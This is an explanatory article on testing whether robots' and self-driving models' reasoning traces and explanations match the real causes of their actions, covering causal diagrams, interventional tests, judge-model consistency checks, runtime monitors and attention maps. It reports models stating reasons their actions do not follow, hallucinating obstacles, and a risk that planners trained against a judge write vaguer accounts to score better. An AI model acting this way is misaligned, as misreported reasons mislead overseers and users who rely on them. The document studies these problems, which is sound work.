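# Checking Whether a Robot's Account of Its Actions Matches Their Real Causes

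## What a robot says about itself and what would make it true

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a household robot. Many newer agents also produce accounts, which are statements about why they act. Some write a reasoning trace, often called chain-of-thought, before they move. Others explain an action after they have chosen or finished it, usually in answer to a question.

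People ask robots to explain their actions when those actions are puzzling. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) describe a person who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person may want to know what the robot is doing, how it will get a cold drink from the pantry, and why it went there. The answer "Your younger brother drank it this morning" would explain the robot's choice, provided it is true. They add that people commonly believe robots do not lie and always have their facts right, so few listeners would question a false answer.

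A robot can give a false account of its actions without malfunctioning or intending to deceive. The computation that produces the account may draw very little on the computation that produced the movement, and the account can sound right either way.

### Four claims in one sentence

Take a delivery robot on a pavement. It stops, and its account is "I stopped because a person stepped out." That short sentence contains four claims:

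1. Presence: a person stepped out in front of the robot.
2. Movement: the robot stopped.
3. Difference: without the person, the robot would not have stopped.
4. Completeness: nothing that the account leaves out did the work.

A camera recording and a wheel log can establish whether the person was there and how the robot moved, if their timing is checked carefully. If the wheels began to slow before the person left the doorway, the robot's account is doubtful. No recording can establish whether the person made a difference, because that depends on what the robot would have done in a run that never took place. Someone has to recreate that run as closely as possible by giving the robot the same scene without the person.

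Completeness is harder to define. No account is literally complete, since the stop also needed working brakes and a charged battery, and Sakai and Nagai point out that a full explanation of every action would overwhelm the user. A sensible standard is that an account is complete if nothing it leaves out would change a listener's understanding of the stop. Suppose the robot always halts at a painted line, and the person happened to step out just there. An account that mentions only the person is then incomplete. The line also interferes with testing the claim that the person made a difference, because the robot would have stopped anyway, although the person might have been enough to stop it on an unpainted stretch. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A tester who removes only the named cause can wrongly conclude that it played no part.

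### How a vision-language-action model produces movement and text

Most of these agents are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and text and output robot actions. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Encoders turn image patches, the words of the instruction and the robot's joint positions into tokens, the units that the network processes. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, maps these input tokens to output tokens. Some outputs are words, and others encode a short sequence of movements. The network learns mainly by imitation, as training raises the probability of the movements that a demonstrator made in the same situation. In many recent VLAs, a smaller set of weights called the "action expert"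 performs the last step by refining random noise into continuous movement.

One network can output both words and movements, so developers can have it write text first and feed that text into the step that produces the movement. That text is the reasoning trace. An after-the-fact explanation is an answer that the network, or a second one, generates from the available images and records when a person asks a question.

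A few models recur in the research. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls household robots with arms. It first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot-arm model of the same name, which writes a trace word by word and then outputs all parts of the movement in parallel.

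The others drive cars. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced an NVIDIA model that takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a "Chain of Causation" linking the scene to a driving decision, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA has since renamed it Alpamayo 1, according to the company's *LLM Info*, but researchers mostly use the old name. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 also answers users' questions, so a single model can now give both kinds of account. *ORION* (2025) describes a driving model of the same name, in which a language model reasons about the scene and emits a "planning token" that a separate planner uses to generate the path.

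Formulas in this literature can suggest more dependence than they establish. Yin and colleagues write the behaviour of a model that reasons before acting as

P(A, R | V, L) = P(A | V, L, R) · P(R | V, L)

Here V is the visual input, L the instruction, R the reasoning trace and A the action. The right-hand side is the probability of producing R given V and L, times the probability of doing A given V, L and R. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities, so the equation doesn't guarantee that the action depends on the reasoning. If the trace has no effect on the action, P(A | V, L, R) equals P(A | V, L) and the equation is still correct.

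In the formula for π0.5, Black and colleagues let the movement depend on the images, the joint positions and the predicted subtask, but not on the original instruction. "Put away the dishes" can affect the arm only through a subtask such as "pick up the plate", so the subtask text must influence the movement if the robot is to follow instructions. But the images also affect the movement directly, and a listener who hears "pick up the plate" learns what the robot will do but not why.

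### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram draws arrows from causes to effects. Three of them fit the delivery robot, and they differ in where the account sits.

In the mediator diagram, the arrows run from scene to account to action. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. For example, a person appears, the network outputs "person ahead, stop", and that text causes the robot to stop. If the account is a mediator, changing its content changes the robot's movement.

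In the common-cause diagram, the scene causes the account and the action separately, with no arrow between them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) contains a clear case from driving. When the researchers slightly altered a text input that the model receives alongside the images, its reasoning still correctly identified a red light and the need to wait, but the planner followed the altered input and produced a plan to move.

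The rationalization diagram runs from scene to action to account. The robot stops, for whatever reason, and the text generator then finds something in view that would make a stop sensible. The system that Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* has this link from action to account, since its explanation generator receives the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course as inputs. The diagram shows causal order, so the account can still appear on screen before the action. A network's internal computations can settle the movement before the network writes the first word. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that even a coherent trace may explain the action after the fact rather than determine it.

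Real models combine the structures in these diagrams. The part of Alpamayo that produces the path has access to both the image features and the network's stored record of the trace, so the scene and the account can each influence the action, though how strongly each does so is an open question.

The diagram alone does not determine whether the sentence is true. If the person causes the robot to stop and, by a separate route, causes the network to write the sentence, all four claims can hold even though the sentence had no effect on the stop. But nothing in this common-cause diagram keeps the sentence true when the two routes diverge, as they did at the red light.

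A trace that appears before the action also suggests that this reasoning led to this movement, which goes beyond the four claims. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a "double promise". If a driving model's trace states that it will slow down for a pedestrian entering the crosswalk, the double promise is that the stated reason contributes to the maneuver and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing.

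Either claim can hold without the other. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban road in the driving simulator CARLA. Its traces named speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car did not finish the route in any of four trials. With a substitute trace telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. The original traces had kept the car from finishing, so a trace can be a genuine mediator and still fail the presence claim. Such errors may be rarer on real roads, because CARLA looks unlike the real-world footage that Alpamayo learned from.

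### Faithful, plausible and useful

An account is faithful if it reports what caused the action. It is plausible if it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A reasoning trace is useful if writing it improves the agent's performance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this last property "functional" and treats it as separate from faithfulness.

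Kim and colleagues made an early distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. They separated introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state and represent causal relationships between its input and its behaviour, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. They thought rationalizations could help people accept self-driving cars but would do less to help people understand or predict them. Both versions of their generator produce explanations after the controller has chosen an action, but the introspective version also uses the controller's attention, the weights it places on parts of the image. An explanation produced after the action can therefore still be faithful if the generator has access to what happened inside the controller.

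Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) generalized this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their standard example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful is a text generator trained on explanations written by humans. This training encourages the generator to write what people would write, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

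Much of what robots learn to say about actions comes from explanations written by people or models that had no part in those actions. For their training data, Kim and colleagues asked annotators to watch dashboard video and explain the driver's actions as a driving instructor would. They acknowledge that these "ground truth" explanations are often rationalizations themselves, since an observer wrote them, and that nobody can obtain a human explanation of what the controller was "thinking". DeepThinkVLA learned to reason from traces that were also written afterward. Yin and colleagues picked key moments in recorded demonstrations by looking for changes in the gripper, had a large vision-language model write the reasoning for those moments, and trained a smaller model to fill in the rest.

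The underlying language models are also very good at sounding plausible, whether or not what they say is accurate. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this to training on a broad range of human writing and then on human feedback, which helps the models imitate human patterns of reasoning.

Asking people to rate a robot's accounts does not show whether those accounts match the real causes of its actions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment measures plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but the highlights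 would not show how the system reached its answers. Inaccurate explanations are most dangerous when someone relies on the reasons themselves, as in their example of a judge who takes a prediction of reoffending and its explanation at face value.

Whether a trace improves a robot's performance is a separate question from whether it gives the real causes of the robot's actions. Yin and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without a trace, using the same reinforcement learning. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the model succeeded 97.0% of the time with the trace and 93.8% without it. In another design, which used a single word-by-word decoder for both words and movements, adding a trace lowered success from 85.5% to 81.3%. These figures measure whether a trace helps, but they don't explain why. It might help because it states a good plan that the arm then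 follows, or because writing it gives the network extra steps of computation, whatever the words are.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on causation, they changed the robot's joint limits so that familiar movements no longer had their usual effect. Success fell by 24.4 percentage points for the finished model, and by 27.7 points when they hid the trace from it. The trace evidently had some influence on the robot's movements, but the 3.3-point difference is modest, and hiding the trace is not the same as changing its content. Yin and colleagues call their causal analysis functional rather than mechanistic.

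Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the predicted path often came closer to the human driver's even where an annotator judged the reasoning unchanged or worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must misdescribe some cases. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and which inputs. For example, a delivery robot's accounts might be dependable when it stops for people but worthless when it stops for kerbs, and knowing this could be very useful to its owner.

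### The interventional definition

If faithfulness concerns causes, a definition has to mention what happens when someone changes the cause. For a reasoning trace, the quantity to look at is

p(a | do(z = z′), o)

The letter p stands for probability, a for the action, such as stopping, and the vertical bar means "given". The observation o is everything the agent's sensors deliver, and here it stays fixed. The trace the agent would have written is z, and z′ is a different trace. The operator do( ), from causal inference, means that the tester sets the trace to z′ instead of waiting for the agent to write one. The whole expression gives the probability of each action when the agent faces the same scene but continues from reasoning it did not write. If the trace is a mediator, this probability shifts when the meaning of z′ changes.

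Without the do, the expression p(a | z = z′) describes only how the action correlates with the trace. Suppose the delivery robot's trace reads "person ahead" in 100 recorded runs, and the robot stops in 98 of them. In another 900 runs the trace reads "path clear", and it stops in 9. This close match fits the mediator diagram and the common-cause diagram equally well, because a person in the scene could cause the stop through the trace or cause the trace and the stop separately. More recordings of the undisturbed robot would not distinguish the two diagrams, but overwriting each trace with "path clear" in the 100 scenes with a person would. The robot should then stop in about 1 of the 100 if the text alone drives the action, and in about 98 if the scene drives the text and the action separately.

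Nguyen and colleagues first measured how often each model's stated intent agreed with its change of speed. ORION did best, with agreement between 74% and 100% across scenarios and distances, while agreement for both Alpamayo models fell much lower as the car approached an obstacle. They then replaced the models' reasoning traces with new text. ORION's path shifted, but not in line with the text's meaning, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 braked when the text described invented obstacles and sped up when the text called for it. Anyone ranking the models by agreement alone would have wrongly concluded that ORION's reasoning guided its driving more than Alpamayo 1.5's did.

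Foutter and colleagues give a stricter version of the definition. They divide the trace into a scene description, a justification and a decision, and require that a change to any of these carry through the later steps to the action, and that nothing affect the action except through this chain. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera images show. This standard is too strong for an actual car. "Turn right" does not specify where the kerb is, and a car that steered by those words alone would hit it. A workable standard lets the car use the images for the details of the movement, as long as the trace determines the decision it states.

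Even a workable version of the test has limits. Nguyen and colleagues caution that strong visual evidence can mask a contribution from the text, so an action that doesn't change under one substitution does not prove that the trace has no effect in any scene. The test also doesn't vary the scene, so it can show that the words "person ahead" stop the robot, but not that a person's presence causes the network to write them.

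The formula does not help with an after-the-fact explanation, because the robot has already stopped and editing its answer cannot change that. The tester has to change the scene or the network's internal state instead, removing the person while leaving everything else in place, and then check whether the robot still stops and what reason it gives.

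## Comparing the account with the scene and the movement

The easiest test of an account is a consistency check, which alters nothing. The tester searches a recording of the camera images, the robot's words and its movement for mismatches. This works on old logs and requires no access to the network's weights.

Suppose the delivery robot writes: "A person has stepped out of the doorway on the left. They are about to cross my path. Stop." The check then has four steps:

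1. Split the account into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision.
2. Compare the description with the camera image from that moment. Is there a person, and are they on the left?
3. Compare each statement with the next. A person about to cross is a reason to stop, but a person walking away is not.
4. Compare the decision with the movement.

The last step needs a numerical definition of each maneuver. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) counts a planned path as a stop if the car's final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, and as a turn if the car moves more than a metre to the stated side. These thresholds can decide the result. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes gently for a red light, at 2 m/s², is still moving at about 1 m/s after 6.4 seconds, roughly when Alpamayo's planned path ends. By this definition the car did not stop, even though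 its account was accurate.

### Five links and a judge

Foutter and colleagues turned the procedure into five yes-or-no questions about a driving model's output. Each output contains a scene description, a justification, a decision such as "yield, lane keeping", and a path of 24 points covering six seconds. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides whether each of these links holds:

- E1: the scene description fits the camera image.
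- E2: the justification fits the camera image.
- E3: the decision fits the justification.
- E4: the path carries out the decision.
- E5: the path does what the justification describes.

E5 is included because decision labels are coarse. For example, a justification might describe a complete stop when the label is "yield" and the path only slows. E3 and E4 could then pass, and only E5 would fail.

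The main text describes E2 differently, as a link from the scene description to the justification. But the judge is instructed to use the image and ignore the description. A justification that contradicts the planner's own description of the scene can therefore still pass E2 if the image supports it. An output counts as consistent overall only if all five links pass.

To check Gemini's verdicts, four people labelled 100 outputs. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the link. Raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy, because a judge that always answers "consistent" will score well if nearly all links hold. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, corrects for this. Gemini's kappa against the human majority was 0.83 for E3, about 0.74 for E4 and E5, 0.68 for E1 and only 0.52 for E2.

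The human annotators also disagreed most about the image. On E1, three annotators agreed with each other fairly well (kappa between 0.64 and 0.73), but the fourth's agreement with them was only about 0.26. Judging whether two sentences adequately describe a street scene is harder than judging whether a path slows down, and using a judge model does not remove that difficulty.

### Rewarding a planner for consistency

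Foutter and colleagues then trained a small model, Pinocchio, to give the same verdicts as Gemini. They used 40,000 records in four equal parts: Gemini's annotations of human driving, a planner's own outputs, records with one field swapped in from another scene, and records into which Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent cases and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, was 87% on 250 held-out annotations, ranging from 78% on E2 to 94% on E3.

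Pinocchio's verdicts became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. For each of about 100,000 driving scenes, the planner produced 16 outputs, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was

r = −(trajectory error) + log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅

The trajectory error is the average distance between the planned points and the points the human driver reached. Each P is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that the link is consistent. Because of the logarithms, a single broken link carries a large penalty, so a good description of the scene can't make up for a path that contradicts the planner's reasoning. Five links at 0.9 contribute about −0.5, whereas four links at 0.99 and one at 0.01 contribute about −4.6.

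The training scenes came from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All the planners below started from the same model, which had learned only by imitation. Each link score is the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged to have passed.

| What the planner's further training rewarded | Trajectory error (m) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
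| No further training | 6.117 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Accurate path | 4.169 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Match with reference reasoning, scored by an untuned judge | 4.282 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Path more probable with the reasoning than without it | 5.546 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Path more probable with its own reasoning than with another maneuver's | 4.196 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
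| Accurate path and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.324 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

Fully consistent outputs rose from 27.7% to 61.4% with Pinocchio, but not all of the gain came from Pinocchio. Rewarding accurate paths alone brought the figure to 43.4%. An off-the-shelf judge with no special training brought it to 57.5% and beat Pinocchio on the two image links, where Pinocchio makes the most mistakes. Pinocchio was better at getting the path to match the words. The gain in consistency came with a trajectory error 3.7% higher than that of the most accurate planner on the German test, a gap the paper's text gives as about 5%.

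Two of the other rewards are meant to make the path depend on the reasoning trace. The first, which rewards a path for being more probable with the trace than without it, slightly lowered the share of fully consistent outputs, to 25.0%. The second, which compares the planner's own trace with one for another maneuver, raised the share to 43.9%, but rewarding accurate paths alone did almost exactly as well. Neither result suggests that rewarding reliance on the trace improves consistency more than rewarding accurate paths does.

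There are grounds for caution about the 61.4% figure. Gemini both supplied the labels from which Pinocchio learned and scored the finished planners, so some of the gain may be a better fit to Gemini's labeling and scoring tendencies. The comparison with human annotators used outputs from before this training. Gemini is also instructed to pass a justification that makes no specific claim about speed or steering, so a planner could score better on E5 by writing vaguer justifications. Anyone who trains against such a judge should check whether the accounts have become less specific.

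### Why the link rates do not multiply

The first row of the table allows a useful calculation. If the five links failed independently of each other, the share of outputs passing all five would be

0.480 × 0.685 × 0.951 × 0.601 × 0.432 ≈ 0.081

or about 8%. The observed share was 27.7%, more than three times as high. The errors must therefore cluster: an output that fails one link tends to fail others too, which leaves more outputs with no failure at all.

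Gemini found 277 clean outputs out of 1,000. If passing one check were independent of passing the others, about 81 would be expected. Only 432 of the 1,000 outputs passed E5, so at most 432 could have been clean, and checking E5 alone would have caught 568 of the 723 flawed outputs.

Part of the clustering comes from overlap between the links. E4 and E5 both concern the path, so one bad path can break both. Hard scenes probably contribute as well, since an empty straight road offers few chances for error. The judge may also contribute. Gemini gave all five verdicts in a single response, and a negative verdict on one link may have made a negative verdict on the next more likely.

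Averaging the link rates would be misleading. The average for the imitation-only planner is 63%, but barely a quarter of its outputs were consistent throughout.

### Painting hazards into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether training for consistency helps when something unusual happens. They took 66 of the German scenes and used an image generator to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. This goes beyond a consistency check because it changes the scene. Gemini compared each planner's output before and after the change and scored three things: whether the reasoning identified the hazard and a suitable reaction, whether the path changed sensibly in response, and whether the reasoning and the path fitted each other and the hazard. Only full marks counted as success.

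On the third measure, the planner trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. That is about five scenes against three, a gap that chance could easily produce, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference in the paths is more substantial. The Pinocchio planner reacted properly in 31.8% of its paths, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 15.4%. In one scene with a painted cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing.

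In the same test, the Pinocchio planner's path reacted properly to the hazard in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning identified the hazard and a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car avoided a hazard that its account did not properly explain. None of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, so Foutter and colleagues treat the test as an indication of direction rather than a measure of driving skill.

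### One model, two apparently conflicting results

Mayumu and colleagues examined 300 outputs from *Alpamayo-R1*'s driving model, three for each of 100 real driving clips. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5% and conclude that the model's reasoning matches the scene less than half the time. That summary is misleading because the 42.5% is the average of two quite different scores.

The first score, for the objects the account names, is 35.3%. It is the number of objects both named and present, divided by the number either named or present and relevant. Suppose an account mentions only the car ahead, and the scene also contains two other relevant objects, a pedestrian and a car in the next lane. The account scores one out of three, although it contains no false statement. The hallucination rate was only 8.9%, so most of the shortfall must come from omitted objects rather than invented ones.

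Some of those omissions could matter a great deal. In 94 cases, a third of those checked, the account left out a pedestrian. But the check counts anyone up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. An account that leaves out a person walking along the pavement behind the car may still include everything that matters to a listener.

The second score, 49.6%, measures whether the planned path carried out the stated actions. A separate analysis found that mean consistency between reasoning and action was 48.3%. Oddly, this is lower than the rate for every action listed: 100% for keeping the lane and for nudging sideways, 69.0% for slowing down and 62.1% for stopping. Mayumu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and the individual rates are easier to interpret. When the account said the car would stop, the planned path kept it moving 37.9% of the time, though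 some of those cars may have been braking for a stop beyond the end of the path.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites another experiment on the same model that makes its explanations look far more informative. The experiment covered 1,996 scenarios and degraded the images with four strengths of random noise, two extremes of lighting and two levels of fog. The planned path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the degraded image led to a different explanation, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres it moved when the explanation stayed the same.

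Both results can hold because the studies measure different things. Mayumu and colleagues compare a single account with its scene and its path, while the fog-and-noise experiment measures whether the account and the path change together when the image gets worse. For example, a delivery robot might call every person a dog. Its account would be wrong whenever somebody stepped out, yet in thick fog it might write "path clear" and drive on. Because the words and the movement change together, an engineer could use a sudden change in the words as a warning, even though the words were never right.

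The 5.3-fold difference does not show that the text guides the car either. Fog can corrupt the image features used to produce both the text and the path, as in the common-cause diagram. A 4.1-metre shift with no change in the explanation is also not negligible. Mayumu and colleagues found something similar when they blurred the front camera and covered a tenth of its image. In 14.3% of cases the path changed but the explanation did not, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the change.

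In a further 83.4% of cases both changed, and Mayumu and colleagues label these responses faithful. That label is too generous, because changing only the random seed altered the explanation in 88 of their 100 clips. A new explanation after blurring is therefore weak evidence that the blur caused it.

### Checks that run while the robot moves

A consistency check can also run before a movement begins, in time to prevent it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a simulated robot arm. The model controlling the arm writes a plan such as "pick up the soup", but the arm sometimes grasps the cream cheese instead. Before the arm moves, the system samples several possible movements from the model, simulates the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose the outcome that best fits the written plan.

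This raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks, and the system beat earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. It made sense to correct the movement and leave the text alone because, in one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right and most failures came from the arm.

The selection step also gives the text a causal role it might not otherwise have. With a different plan, the vision-language model would tend to choose a different movement, so the plan is a mediator in the combined system, whatever happens inside the original network. But if every sampled movement ends with the cream cheese, no plan can make the arm fetch the soup. A simulated arm can try out its movements in copies of its environment, but a real one would need a model that predicts their outcomes well.

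Yu and colleagues tested a simpler check for cars, which compares the account with the planned path without simulating alternatives. They collected 150 accounts, each paired with a planned path, from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through simulated scenes reconstructed from real journeys. Annotators first judged each account without seeing the path. They found 50 of the 150 unreliable, 43 of them because the account relied on something the images did not support. Accounts of lane keeping were reliable far more often (61 of 75) than accounts of lane changes (16 of 42).

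Of the 100 reliable accounts, 26 stated a maneuver that the path did not carry out. An automated monitor has to find these cases without the annotators' help, and the shape of the road makes this hard. In one example the account reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car does move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the path appears to contradict the account because the road bends right, so the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

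Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor using the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most inconsistencies and raises few false alarms. A monitor that matched phrases to fixed definitions of maneuvers scored 0.38. Judge models that read the raw coordinates of the path scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when they also received the car's position relative to its lane. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistencies with four false alarms, while the phrase-matching monitor caught nine with 13 false alarms. Mayumu and colleagues also used keywords and fixed thresholds, so the phrase-matching monitor's poor result is a reason to be wary of their 48.3% figure.

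Inconsistent paths were unsafe more often than consistent ones. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. However, in a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched the account, so a consistency monitor would not detect them.

Speed is also a problem, because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. With lane information, two judges that reason in text before answering took 3.75 and 30.5 seconds for a typical plan. A model that outputs only a probability for each possible answer took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 consistent pairs. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more real inconsistencies. All these results also depend on someone having already removed the unreliable accounts, which can't be done by hand while the car is moving.

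### Why a consistent account can still be false

Foutter and colleagues are clear that passing every check does not make an account faithful, and they give a short proof of what passing does establish. Write R(u, v) = 1 if step v of an output is consistent with an earlier step u, and 0 otherwise. The consistency of the whole output is the product over the checked pairs:

F = ∏ R(u, v)

F is 1 only if every link holds. Suppose the judge is perfect and the planner is faithful in their strict sense, so each step depends only on the one before it. The decision will then fit the justification, and the path will fit the decision. Because the justification affects the path only through the decision, the path will fit the justification too. Every R is therefore 1, and so is F. So if a perfect judge gives an F of 0, the planner is not faithful in this sense.

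An F of 1 does not prove that the trace caused the movement. A network can get the same score by computing its path directly from the image and writing a flawless trace alongside it, even though the trace has no effect on the path.

The forward direction also has a weakness, because the proof assumes that a step produced from the previous one will fit its meaning. A badly trained network might turn left whenever its trace reads "turn right". The text would then fully control the car, but E4 would still fail. The imaginary speed bumps that held Alpamayo 1.5 back in CARLA are a real case of a trace that failed the comparison with the scene but still affected the driving. A failed link therefore means that some part of the account is wrong, but the text may still have had an influence.

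Consistency and influence need separate tests. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, counts reasoning as faithful only if the output is consistent from start to finish and the reasoning has a causal effect on what follows. Tests of ORION by Nguyen and colleagues show why agreement alone is not enough for cars either.

Even a formal definition can confuse the two. Mayumu and colleagues propose that a perfectly faithful model should satisfy

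I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the reasoning, T the path and X the scene. The left-hand side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the path to someone who already knows the scene. But this is zero in the common-cause diagram, where the scene produces the text and the path separately. If the text guides the car, and the same scene can lead to different texts, then knowing which text the model wrote does help to predict the path, and the quantity is above zero. The formula would reject a trace that does its job. Fortunately, none of their measured rates depends on it.

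Some newer models use separate components to produce answers and driving paths. In September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released one such model, Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, as an open driving model (TechNode, 2026). According to Qwen, the language model answers questions about the scene, while a separate "Planning Expert" generates the path from the same internal representations. An answer about why the car braked therefore need not draw on the planner's computation. The team's technical report, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), presents competitive results in 3D perception, scene understanding and planning, but none of these measures whether an explanation fits a maneuver. The model does output the objects it detects, so a tester could at least compare those detections with the objects it names in an answer.

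The delivery robot that always halts at a painted line would pass every check if a person stepped out there and its account said it stopped for them. The person is in the image, a person ahead is a good reason to stop, and the wheels stop. More recordings would help if some showed the same line with nobody near it. The robot would halt again, and its account would fail a check because it would either cite a person who isn't there or leave the stop unexplained. But if a person steps out at the line in every recording, even a very large collection will contain no such failure.

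## Testing whether the agent attends to what it names

When recordings can't show whether the person or the painted line stopped the delivery robot, a tester with access to the robot's network can check how heavily the network weighted each part of the camera image while computing the stop. These weights may help identify the cause. If most of the weight is on the line, an account that names only the person is doubtful.

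### What an attention map records

A transformer processes its tokens in layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from other tokens. The network computes a query vector q for the token that gathers, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token it can gather from. The weight that token i places on token j is

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights of token i add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum Σ_j α_ij v_j. Each layer has several "heads" with their own weights. π0.5 has 18 layers of eight heads, so there can be 144 weights for a single pair of tokens. An attention map usually averages over some or all of them and shows the result on the image, patch by patch.

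People often confuse two attention maps. The word map shows how much weight a word, such as "person", places on each image patch. The action map shows the same for the tokens that become the movement. To support an account, both maps should concentrate on the object it names. If only the word map does, the network has located the person, but the movement may depend on something else. If only the action map does, the network may have written "person" because that word usually appears in its training sentences.

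For models that write a reasoning trace first, *More Than Meets the Eye?* also measures the share of the planned path's attention that goes to the trace rather than to inputs such as the car's own motion. This measurement involves no image. A low share suggests that the plan makes little use of the trace, but a high share is only correlational evidence that the plan depends on it.

### Scoring the maps

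The two invented maps below show the percentage of the delivery robot's attention on each patch of a 16-patch grid. The person covers the two patches in bold, and the painted line crosses the bottom row.

| Row | Word map, column 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Action map, column 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | **36** | 2 | 2 | 2 | **10** | 2 | 2 |
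| 3 | 2 | **36** | 2 | 2 | 2 | **10** | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Let A_j be the weight on patch j, M the set of patches inside the object's outline, |M| the number of patches in M, and n the number of patches in the image. H is the set of patches with the highest weights, usually the top tenth, which here means the top two.

| Score | Formula | Word map | Action map |
|---|---|---|---|
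| Share inside the outline | Σ_{j∈M} A_j / Σ_j A_j | 72% | 20% |
| Ratio to the image average | share ÷ (\|M\| / n) | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Overlap score | \|H ∩ M\| / \|H ∪ M\| | 2/2 = 1 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Peak on the object | is the highest A_j in M? | yes | no |

The divergence between the maps is

D = Σ_j A_j(action) · ln[A_j(action) / A_j(word)] ≈ 0.99

and it would be 0 if they were identical. It doesn't show where the maps land, since two maps that both concentrated on the sky would also have a divergence of 0.

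The scores can disagree. A tester should score the rival causes as well as the named one, because a ratio that seems to support the account can be lower than a rival's. The person's ratio of 1.6 means that the action map gives the person more weight than an average patch, but the line has a ratio of 2.4 and 60% of the weight. The maximum overlap score depends on the object's size. On an image of 256 patches, the top tenth is about 26 patches, so an object that covers only five can score at most 5/26, or 0.19.

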